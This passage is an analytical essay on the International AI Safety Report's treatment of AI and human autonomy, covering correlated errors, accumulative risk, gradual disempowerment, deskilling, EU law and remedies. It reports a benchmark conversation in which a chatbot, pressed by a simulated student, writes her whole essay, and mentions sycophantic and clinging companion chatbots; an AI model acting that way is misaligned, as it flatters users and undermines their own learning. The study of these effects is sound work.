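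The claim about shared errors has much less evidence behind it. In section 2.3.2, Bengio and colleagues cite no study of whether people who use the same model make the same mistakes. A simple calculation shows why it would matter if they did. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each judges independently and is right 60% of the time. The majority is right about 98% of the time, because individual mistakes mostly cancel out. Now suppose they all ask the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, and vote as it advises. Each voter is now more accurate, but the majority is right only 80% of the time.

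Nobody in this example has lost a skill, and a study of individuals would find only an improvement. The same problem affects second opinions. A shopkeeper who doubts her accountant can ask another, but this protects her less if both accountants put her question to the same model.

People's errors were never fully independent, because people read the same newspapers and went to similar schools. They therefore have less independence to lose than the voters in the example. Chatbots also differ from one another. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) mentions reports that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions and that xAI has promoted its chatbot Grok as "anti-woke". A sycophantic chatbot also gives different answers to users with different opinions. Those varied answers would prevent everyone from making the same mistake, but they could cause another collective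 harm by making people surer of opposing views.

### Accumulative risk

Bengio and colleagues cite a philosophical paper, Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), for the idea that such effects accumulate. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. The paper contrasts two routes to such a catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, one extremely capable AI system causes the catastrophe abruptly. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse.

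Kasirzadeh describes the accumulative route in four steps. A local disturbance occurs, such as an error in one automated trading system. It spreads to connected systems, as when other trading systems react to the error. The effects amplify one another, and with each round the whole system becomes less able to correct itself. Eventually the whole system reaches a threshold beyond which even a small shock changes how it behaves.

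Her illustration is set in 2040. AI systems have filled public debate with convincing fakes, hackers can break into household devices, surveillance is almost everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust official information riot. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

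Loss of skill and emotional dependence play almost no part in this scenario. The closest element is manipulation, which Kasirzadeh describes as a threat to individual and collective autonomy. The paper supports the general idea that small harms can combine into a large one, but it provides no evidence that the harms in section 2.3.2 do so.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The example shows how fast a shock can spread, but the world recovered from most of that disruption. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. She replies that the complexity is realistic and should lead researchers to look for thresholds and early warning signs. But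 she acknowledges that validating models of these effects against historical data and experiments remains a major challenge. Until someone does this, the complexity mainly makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises the more serious objection that scenarios of gradual decline include only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat people as onlookers. Disruptive technology has provoked organised resistance, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who demanded limits on AI in 2023. Countries also have different institutions, so the same technology may do lasting damage in one and little in another.

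This is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of the accumulative route allows for temporary recoveries. But Jedlička is right that she does not estimate how strong the resistance might be. His point seems more persuasive about jobs than about autonomy, because people have to notice a harm before they resist it. A worker knows when she has lost her job, but someone whose judgement has slowly worsened, or whose opinions have shifted without her noticing, has less reason to protest.

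The effects might also add up to a benefit. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of the claim that AI erodes society's shared knowledge, points out that people may put the effort they save into harder problems. If they share what they learn, the public could end up knowing more. The paper concludes that the overall direction of the effect is undetermined.

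### Gradual disempowerment and the oversight of AI

Bengio and colleagues cite a different paper for the claim that people with weakened decision-making skills would oversee AI less well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system trying to seize power. However, it argues that this would happen mainly because AI replaces people, whether or not anyone loses a skill.

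Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well, and give two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive, and human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

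Competition drives the process, because a company that keeps people in charge of decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Fixing one system may also weaken another. For example, a government that taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income protects people from poverty, but it also makes them dependent on a state that no longer relies on their work.

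Even a population of experts could lose its influence in this way if nobody needed its labour, so the paper only loosely supports a claim about degraded skills. Its closest link to deskilling is "anticipatory disinvestment", Kulveit and colleagues' term for when people and firms stop investing in abilities that they expect AI to replace. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, suggests another link. Teams of people and AI systems may outcompete people working alone because they are more efficient, even if their work doesn't reflect human values well. A growing share of the economy and culture would then come from people who had partly given up their own judgement.

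The premise about oversight is plausible even without these theories. Someone who can't do a task will usually find it harder to tell when an AI system has done it badly, which is one way passive loss of control could happen. But societies rely on a small number of specialists, not the average person, to check aircraft software or cancer diagnoses. Employers can train and test these specialists without AI, and other AI systems can help them find mistakes.

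The best reply is that experts start out as beginners. In their section on the labour market, Bengio and colleagues cite studies finding that after ChatGPT came out, employment in American jobs exposed to AI fell for younger workers but held steady or rose for older ones. If people become experts by doing junior work, there could be a shortage of experts in twenty years even if today's experts keep all their skills. This is a conjecture, because AI may not have caused the fall and employers could find other ways to train people.

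The safety report cites two papers by members of its own writing group. Kasirzadeh is the sole author of the paper on accumulative risk, and Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. These citations are not independent support for the idea that individual effects add up, though it is normal for specialists to cite their own work. The report presents the idea cautiously, describing these possibilities as "highly speculative" and adding that researchers lack methods to detect or measure such aggregate effects.

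### Whether people could go back

Losing a skill can make it harder to stop using the tool that replaced it. Suppose a translator needs four hours to translate a document by hand and two with AI. After ten years of using AI, she would need eight hours by hand. Then the tool becomes worse or more expensive, so that its total cost to her, counting both time and money, is equivalent to five hours of work. She will keep using it, because working by hand would take her eight hours, while a translator who had never adopted it would still work by hand in four. Whenever the tool's total cost is between four and eight hours of work, the better choice depends on whether the translator relied on AI in the past.

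*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) explores this effect in a mathematical model of a population whose members can copy one another's behaviour. Economists already know that the difficulty of switching can lock people into a product. In the model, people find it harder to leave AI the longer they have used it, because they have lost more of their own skill. Earlier models of this kind had two stable outcomes: either few people use AI and skills are high, or most people use it and skills are low. In such models, a society can move from the first outcome to the second and stay there, even if the conditions that caused the change disappear.

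These models show that a threshold could exist, but their equations assume the erosion that leads to it. Real skills may also recover. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling as an overlooked AI risk, predicts that skills will fade partially over time rather than vanish at once. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists who gave up their AI tool did about as well as before they had it. The translator might get back to four hours after a few months' practice. Someone who had never learned to translate would find it harder, especially if few people were left to teach her.

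Even then, a loss that is hard to reverse may not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that humanity would be permanently disempowered only if it lost its influence and had no realistic way to restore it, and that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to this. A country that needed ten years to retrain its doctors would suffer serious but repairable harm.

### Calculators and satellite navigation

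People have worried about earlier tools too, and societies coped. Calculators reduced the need to practise long division, but they let people solve problems that would have taken too long by hand. Habitual use of satellite navigation is associated with a decline in spatial memory, even among expert drivers, according to *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*. But it also lets drivers find their way around unfamiliar cities. These tools probably weakened some of people's abilities. The loss seems to have mattered little because the tools are cheap, reliable and nearly always available, and because few other abilities depend on the skills they replaced.

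Earlier tools left people free to move on to more complex work, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it can take over that work too. A person using a calculator still has to work out which sum to do and what the answer means, whereas AI systems increasingly do both. If a tool can do almost any mental task, people might have no other work to move on to.

A chatbot's bad advice can go unnoticed for years, whereas a calculator almost never gets a sum wrong and a driver following a satnav soon notices a wrong turning. A chatbot can also influence what its user wants, which a calculator does not do.

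The comparison with satellite navigation is still useful against the simplest version of the worry, that losing any skill to a machine harms society. It is less reassuring than it seems, because satellite navigation also shows how a minor loss for each person can become a problem for everyone. A driver whose phone fails can ask a passer-by for directions, but if the satellite signal fails across a whole city, the passers-by may be lost too. Each person relied on other people's skill as a fallback, and testing drivers one at a time would not show that this fallback had gone.

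### The definition in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has a stricter test for systemic risk. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which sets out how its signatories will manage such risks, reproduces the legal definition. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from a model's developer to the businesses that build on it and their customers.

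The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The safety report discusses all four, but as malicious use or malfunctions rather than as systemic risks. Human autonomy is not on the Code's list.

Autonomy harms could meet most of the legal test, since chatbots have enormous reach and a widespread loss of judgement would surely affect society as a whole. The link to high-impact capabilities is harder to prove, because people can also come to rely too much on cheap, older models. Someone would have to show that the most advanced models create a risk of overreliance or dependence that less advanced ones do not. That may be true, for example if people check a model less as it becomes more accurate, but the evidence in section 2.3.2 doesn't establish it.

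Emotional dependence is the most likely of these effects to qualify as a systemic risk, because the Code lists risks to public mental health among the examples that signatories draw on when they look for further systemic risks. A writing assistant with an accidental slant would probably not count as harmful manipulation, which the Code defines as involving the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour.

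According to *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a model can also count as presenting systemic risks because its reach gives it a significant impact on the market. That classifies the model, but each risk still has to meet the definition. The Code also lists features that help make a risk systemic, such as setting off other risks and being difficult to reverse. Autonomy harms would have both if the argument for accumulation were correct, but they would still need the essential features.

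### Data that could show an aggregate effect

No study published by November 2026 appears to have measured a loss of autonomy across a whole society. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* finds partial support for an erosion of knowledge, but no evidence that establishes it across a society. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) says that current evidence does not establish that handing mental work to AI alters cognitive development or brain ageing on a large scale. *Who's in Charge?* examines real conversations, which are closer to everyday life than an experiment but can't show what happens to the institutions where the users work. The ten years of records from a tutoring program are the closest to what is needed because they include supervised tests, but they cover only students who used that program.

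A national average could hide the effect. If one worker in five relied on AI heavily enough to lose 0.2 standard deviations of some skill, the average would fall by only 0.04 standard deviations. To detect that reliably, researchers would have to test about 10,000 people before and another 10,000 afterwards, and they still wouldn't know whether AI had caused it. They would learn more by repeatedly testing how well people perform without AI in schools, hospitals or offices that adopted it at different times. If skills fell first where AI was adopted first, AI would be a more likely cause than a pandemic or a curriculum change that affected everyone at once.

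Researchers would also have to distinguish a real loss from a change in where an activity takes place. If people ask fewer questions on a public forum, they may have stopped thinking about the subject, or they may be asking a chatbot instead. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* concludes that no figure from a single platform can show which has happened.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular culture that people create, and the role of AI in drafting laws. These figures would show how far AI was replacing people but not whether people could still do the work, since a company that delegated many decisions might still employ managers who could make them. Researchers could study whether an institution can still manage alone by looking at what happens when its AI system goes down. A hospital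 would have lost skills if it began to miss diagnoses during the outage, but not if it only slowed down. If several hospitals relied on the same model, an outage would also show whether they could still send patients to one another.

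## Proposed remedies and what they cost

The International AI Safety Report lists ways to protect people's autonomy without recommending any. Most would have people do more of their own thinking, which takes back some of the time and effort that AI saves them. Several come from research on older machines, and researchers have tested few of them on people who use chatbots in everyday life.

### Making people think before they accept

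One long-standing remedy for automation bias is to hold people accountable for their decisions. Someone who expects to explain a decision later has a reason to check it now, and the aviation research suggests that this helps. But claims officers who are judged on how many files they close are under pressure to accept every suggestion. Accountability can even encourage deference, because a doctor who wrongly overrides an AI system may face harder questions than one who makes the same mistake by following it.

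Another approach is to change the software. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt a quick judgement so that the person has to reason. The 199 participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it picked the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals.

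With the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the think-first designs, they had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. Another version had no AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Think-first designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
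| Chose the right one when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The think-first designs clearly reduced overreliance, but they didn't make people more accurate overall. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with the think-first ones. If those rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, the think-first designs would lower overall accuracy by two or three percentage points. The drop in accuracy when the AI was right may be due to chance, but it shows why such designs suit unreliable systems best.

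Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence for this is correlational. People who liked and trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong, which could mean that people dislike effort, or just that trusting people check less. On average, people liked the think-first designs about as much as the ordinary ones (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5, not a significant difference), though they found the think-first designs more complex. The dislike was clearer among people who enjoy mental effort, who also benefited most.

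Later results are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, three forcing designs failed to reduce bias when 373 people used AI recommendations to judge whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Explanations don't reliably help either. Across five studies with 731 people, they reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. This condition is hard to meet when, for example, a chatbot summarises a long report that the user hasn't read.

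### A reliance drill, step by step

An organisation can test whether its staff notice faulty AI output instead of redesigning the software. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) compares these tests to the fake scam emails that many companies send their employees. Its main example is a medical practice where AI drafts replies to patients' emails and doctors edit the drafts or send them unchanged.

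The investigators first choose a mistake to plant, such as a wrong dose. It must be small enough for a careless reader to miss but serious enough to affect a patient's health. They then assess the risk, which is low in this case because the email system can block the altered message, most enquiries are not urgent, and doctors can suspend the drill if one is.

During the drill, the AI inserts a mistake into perhaps one draft in a thousand. Doctors pass if they spot and report the mistake, and fail if they try to send the message. Investigators then check for harm and talk to the doctors, partly to keep them from starting to reject good drafts. A doctor who fails gets a warning, and might have to take a course if she keeps failing. If many doctors fail, the practice may need more safeguards or, in an extreme case, may have to stop using the tool.

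A doctor who handles 50 drafts a day would see a planted mistake about once every 20 working days. If she catches 90% of such mistakes, she will still fail one drill in ten, so a single failure is weak evidence of how careful she is. A hundred doctors would produce about a hundred results in the same period, enough to estimate the group's failure rate to within about ten percentage points. Drills therefore work better for monitoring an organisation than for judging individuals.

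A failed drill also doesn't prove overreliance, which Hunter and colleagues define as following AI advice on a problem that one would solve better alone. Doctors usually know the right dose, so it is reasonable to assume here that they would have done better alone. In harder work, such as diagnosing a rare disease, the investigators would have to find out how well people do without the AI.

Hunter and colleagues outline a trial of reliance drills with about 150 medical students, but they did not run it. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), a long study of similar drills with scam emails at a large company, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun found that training employees when they fell for a fake email did not make them more resistant, and may have made them less so. Drills could also make staff anxious or push them towards personal chatbots that nobody monitors. In some settings, such as the control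 of nuclear weapons, planting errors in live work would be too dangerous, so staff could face drills only in training.

### Teaching and practice without AI

Bengio and colleagues also mention teaching "AI literacy", roughly the ability to use AI tools effectively and for one's own benefit. They cite the hope that it would let students gain from automation without sacrificing their own development, but describe no study in which it did. Warnings alone did not help Skitka's students, so teaching would probably have to change habits. A course could recommend asking the AI about concepts, as the better learners in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did. But those learners chose that approach themselves, and a course might not persuade other students to adopt it.

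Regular practice without AI is a more direct way to keep a skill, but it may not work if the problem is inattention. The Polish endoscopists were still doing many colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell. If they had become less attentive, doing more of these might not have helped.

Practising without AI can also harm someone other than the person practising. In the Norwegian study, the less experienced doctors found polyps more often while they had AI. If the tool was the reason, a hospital that switches it off to train its doctors will miss polyps in some patients. It could avoid this by having doctors practise on recordings, or by showing them the AI's marks only after they have finished looking.

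Some institutions have begun to check what people understand instead of restricting how they work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets authors use AI, but each submission to its 2027 edition must come with a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee has also limited each author to five submissions and made the submissions public with the authors' names.

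The rule preserves most of the benefit of AI, because authors can delegate as much as they like provided one of them can explain the result. The test is imperfect, because an author could read out an explanation that AI wrote, and viewers can't question a recording. Watching the recordings also takes time. The public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, so watching even ten minutes of each would take nearly 280 hours. In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a proposal for hiring committees to look at only a few of a candidate's recent works and test how well the candidate understands them, which would deal with the first weakness.

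### Rules for AI companions

Developers could make companions less likely to foster dependence by stopping them from flattering users, professing love or asking users to stay. But some of these behaviours may also help users. De Freitas and colleagues found that companions relieve loneliness largely by making people feel heard, and a colder chatbot might do this less well. Developers also have a commercial reason to hesitate, since people trust agreeable chatbots more and are more inclined to return to them.

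Legislators have so far concentrated on suicide, sexual content and deception. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users that includes referring them to crisis services. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it is AI. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take steps to keep sexually explicit material from them. People harmed by a violation can sue. A New York law in force since November 2025 also requires a procedure for suicidal users, and reminders to users of any age that they are not talking to a human.

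These duties are cheap to meet and might save lives, but they do little about emotional dependence. A girl who talks to a companion for an hour every evening would never reach the three-hour reminder. People who consider themselves married to ChatGPT generally know that it is software, so telling them again gives them no new information. An earlier draft of SB 243 addressed dependence more directly by restricting unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a companion, but legislators removed that part. From July 2027, operators must report to the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but those figures won't show how many users are dependent.

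Age limits are a stronger measure. Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to hold open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. The month before, California's governor had vetoed AB 1064, a bill with tighter restrictions, saying it might amount to a complete ban for minors. An age limit would protect children if companions harm them, but it would also cut off any who find companions helpful, and teenagers can move to an ordinary chatbot. Enforcing the limit also requires adults to prove their age or let the company guess it from their behaviour.

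Age checks can also make companies more willing to offer adults intimate conversations. The technology news site Built In reports that OpenAI added safety features for children while announcing that verified adults could soon have erotic conversations with its chatbot. It also reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into how AI companies measure and monitor harm to minors.

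### Automation bias in EU law

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Under Article 14(4)(b), the company that provides such a system must enable the people overseeing it to "remain aware" that they may tend to over-rely on its output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

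Suppose a bank buys an AI system that recommends whether to grant loans. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the bank decides how many applications each employee must process in an hour. The provider's choices and the bank's can both affect automation bias, yet Article 14 mentions only the provider's duty. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the bank shares this duty, because Article 26 requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and support.

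Laux and Ruschemeier think a provider that only displayed a warning would be doing too little to meet the duty, since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But if the law requires results, someone has to prove that a provider or a bank failed to achieve them. When a bank employee approves the system's mistaken refusal of a loan, she may have deferred to the system or made the same mistake independently. One decision isn't enough to tell which, and an experiment to find out how she and her colleagues usually behave would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at evidence such as time stamps. If these show that she approved 40 refusals in ten minutes, she probably didn't read them.

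Often there is no agreed right answer to compare an overseer's decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a system that picks three of ten women and four of ten men for a job interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which fails a common rule of thumb that calls for at least 80%. The overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such thresholds. If she approves the list, it is hard to say whether automation bias played any part.

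The Act also exempts some systems from the high-risk category, including certain systems that are not meant to replace or influence a human assessment without proper review. The provider decides whether its own product qualifies. But automation bias gives reason to doubt that such a system will only support the decision, so the exemption can remove the safeguard where people need it. A strict duty, however, could lead providers to design systems that encourage people to reject too many good recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier interpret the law as treating this as the lesser error, because people still make the decisions, but the bank and its customers would be worse off.

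The duties on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even once the duties apply, Article 14 would not normally cover a student who has a chatbot write her essay at home.

### Measuring how models treat their users

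A test that could show which models undermine people's autonomy would help developers protect it and regulators check whether they had. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, a team led from the MIT Media Lab, is the broadest attempt so far. It combines 26 existing and new sets of tests into 809 measures. Each measure describes something a model should do, such as asking a student guiding questions, or should avoid, such as doing the student's work.

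For each measure, an AI model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. In one, a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course and asks the chatbot to choose. A second AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, plays the learner for up to six exchanges and presses for an answer as the enrolment deadline approaches. A third, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the conversation and judges whether the chatbot showed the behaviour being measured, such as inviting the learner to weigh up the options herself. Ten models went through every scenario, producing 48,540 conversations.

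Overall, the models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline. The model first asked for her own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in". Although it later refused to invent citations, it had already done all of the student's thinking for her.

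These scores probably exaggerate how badly the models behave in ordinary use, because the simulated users were told to make the models fail and to keep trying after a refusal. Reviewers from the team rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 71% of a sample of conversations. The tests also left out the learning modes that some chatbots offer. But real students with deadlines also put pressure on chatbots, so the results are still a useful warning.

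A simulated student can't learn or lose a skill, so ImpactBench measures the model's behavior, not its effect on the user. The evidence linking the two comes from other research, and the link depends on what the user wants. A student who gets a finished essay misses the practice, but an experienced programmer who gets finished code may have chosen well. A chatbot that insisted on teaching her, in order to protect her autonomy, would be disregarding her wishes.

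The automated judge is another source of uncertainty. Outside experts checked some of its verdicts, and it agreed with their majority in 83.3% of the cases that several of them had reviewed. But on the four measures where their reviews overlapped, pairs of experts agreed only 44% to 73% of the time, and least often on whether a chatbot had supported a user's learning step by step. The judge and the simulated user were also among the ten models tested, and the two highest-scoring models came from the same family as the judge. Their scores may be accurate, but a judge from another company would make the ranking more convincing.

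### Access to real conversations

Records of real conversations would show how often people ask for finished essays and what they do next, but AI companies hold them. Bengio and colleagues call this a major gap in the evidence. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025), which they cite, is about social media, not chatbots. It describes what happened after the EU's Digital Services Act required the largest platforms and search engines to give researchers access to public data.

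Mimizuka and colleagues collected 180 survey responses from researchers and interviewed 19. Most of those who had applied for data had been turned down or received no reply, and some who did get access found the tools unusable or lacking the data they needed. Platforms still decided who got access. A similar law for chatbots could easily have the same problems, and it would raise a harder privacy question because people tell chatbots things they would never post in public.

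Researchers can ask users to donate their chat histories, as in the Character.AI survey, but volunteers may not be typical. Companies can also run studies with outside scientists, as OpenAI did with MIT, but the companies then choose which questions to support. Another option is to require companies to publish standard figures without releasing any conversations. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found that 32 of the world's 100 largest companies publicly acknowledged no AI risks. It also cites evidence that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once they had to report them. However, lost autonomy has no agreed unit of measurement, as emissions do.

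### The price of forced practice

Bengio and colleagues point out that people often delegate to AI because it is convenient and practical, so making them work without it removes some of the benefit and goes against their incentives. The more practice they need, the more of the benefit they lose. The translator in the earlier example needs four hours for a document by hand and two with AI. If she does every tenth document by hand, ten documents take her 22 hours instead of 20, and she keeps nine-tenths of the time AI saves. If she had to do half of them by hand, she would lose half the saving. The research doesn't show which amount would be enough to keep her skill.

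How much is lost by working without AI also depends on why the person is doing the task. A school sets an essay to teach the pupil to write and doesn't need the essay itself, so little is lost if she writes it without AI, apart from the effort she would have liked to avoid. An employer needs the translation, so time spent practising reduces output. A company that pays for this practice may lose business to one that doesn't, even if both would be better off with skilled staff in ten years. That is an argument for common rules in professions where the public relies on people being able to work unaided, such as medicine and aviation.

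Compulsion is harder to defend for most other adults. If a person has decided to let AI handle her correspondence, a rule that makes her write her own letters overrides her choice to protect her autonomy. Software that lets her choose between a hint and a full answer would respect that choice better. But in the experiment by Liu, Christian and colleagues, most people who could ask for either said they had mainly asked for answers.

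### Acting early or waiting

Those who want governments to act early often point to social media. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *What Is AI Doing to Humans?*, "the cast-iron evidence came too late", after a generation had grown up with technology that nobody had properly assessed. The centre is a campaign group, and the extent of social media's harm is still disputed, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on that. If AI prevents some children from learning to write or reason, they may find it harder to catch up as adults, and a ten-year study of them will report too late to help them. Comparison groups are also disappearing, and once nearly every pupil uses AI, researchers will struggle to find out how pupils would have done without it.

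The case for waiting is that the harms are uncertain and the remedies can do harm too. If governments had written rules for the chatbots of 2023, many would be poorly suited to today's. A campaign against overreliance could worsen underreliance, which was already the larger problem among the physicians who used CORA. An age limit could take a companion away from a lonely teenager who has nothing better. Mistaken rules can also be hard to repeal, because officials and companies build routines around them.

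The two positions can be partly reconciled, because the remedies differ in how much they would burden people if the worry proved mistaken. A school that tests its pupils without AI each year loses a few hours but gains a record it couldn't reconstruct later. A health service that introduces a new tool in some hospitals before others delays the benefit for some patients but gets a comparison group. Both measures are reasonable to start before there is proof of harm. A ban on AI companions for teenagers, or compulsory unaided work for experienced professionals, would be a much greater burden if it turned out to be unnecessary, so governments have reason to ask for stronger evidence first.
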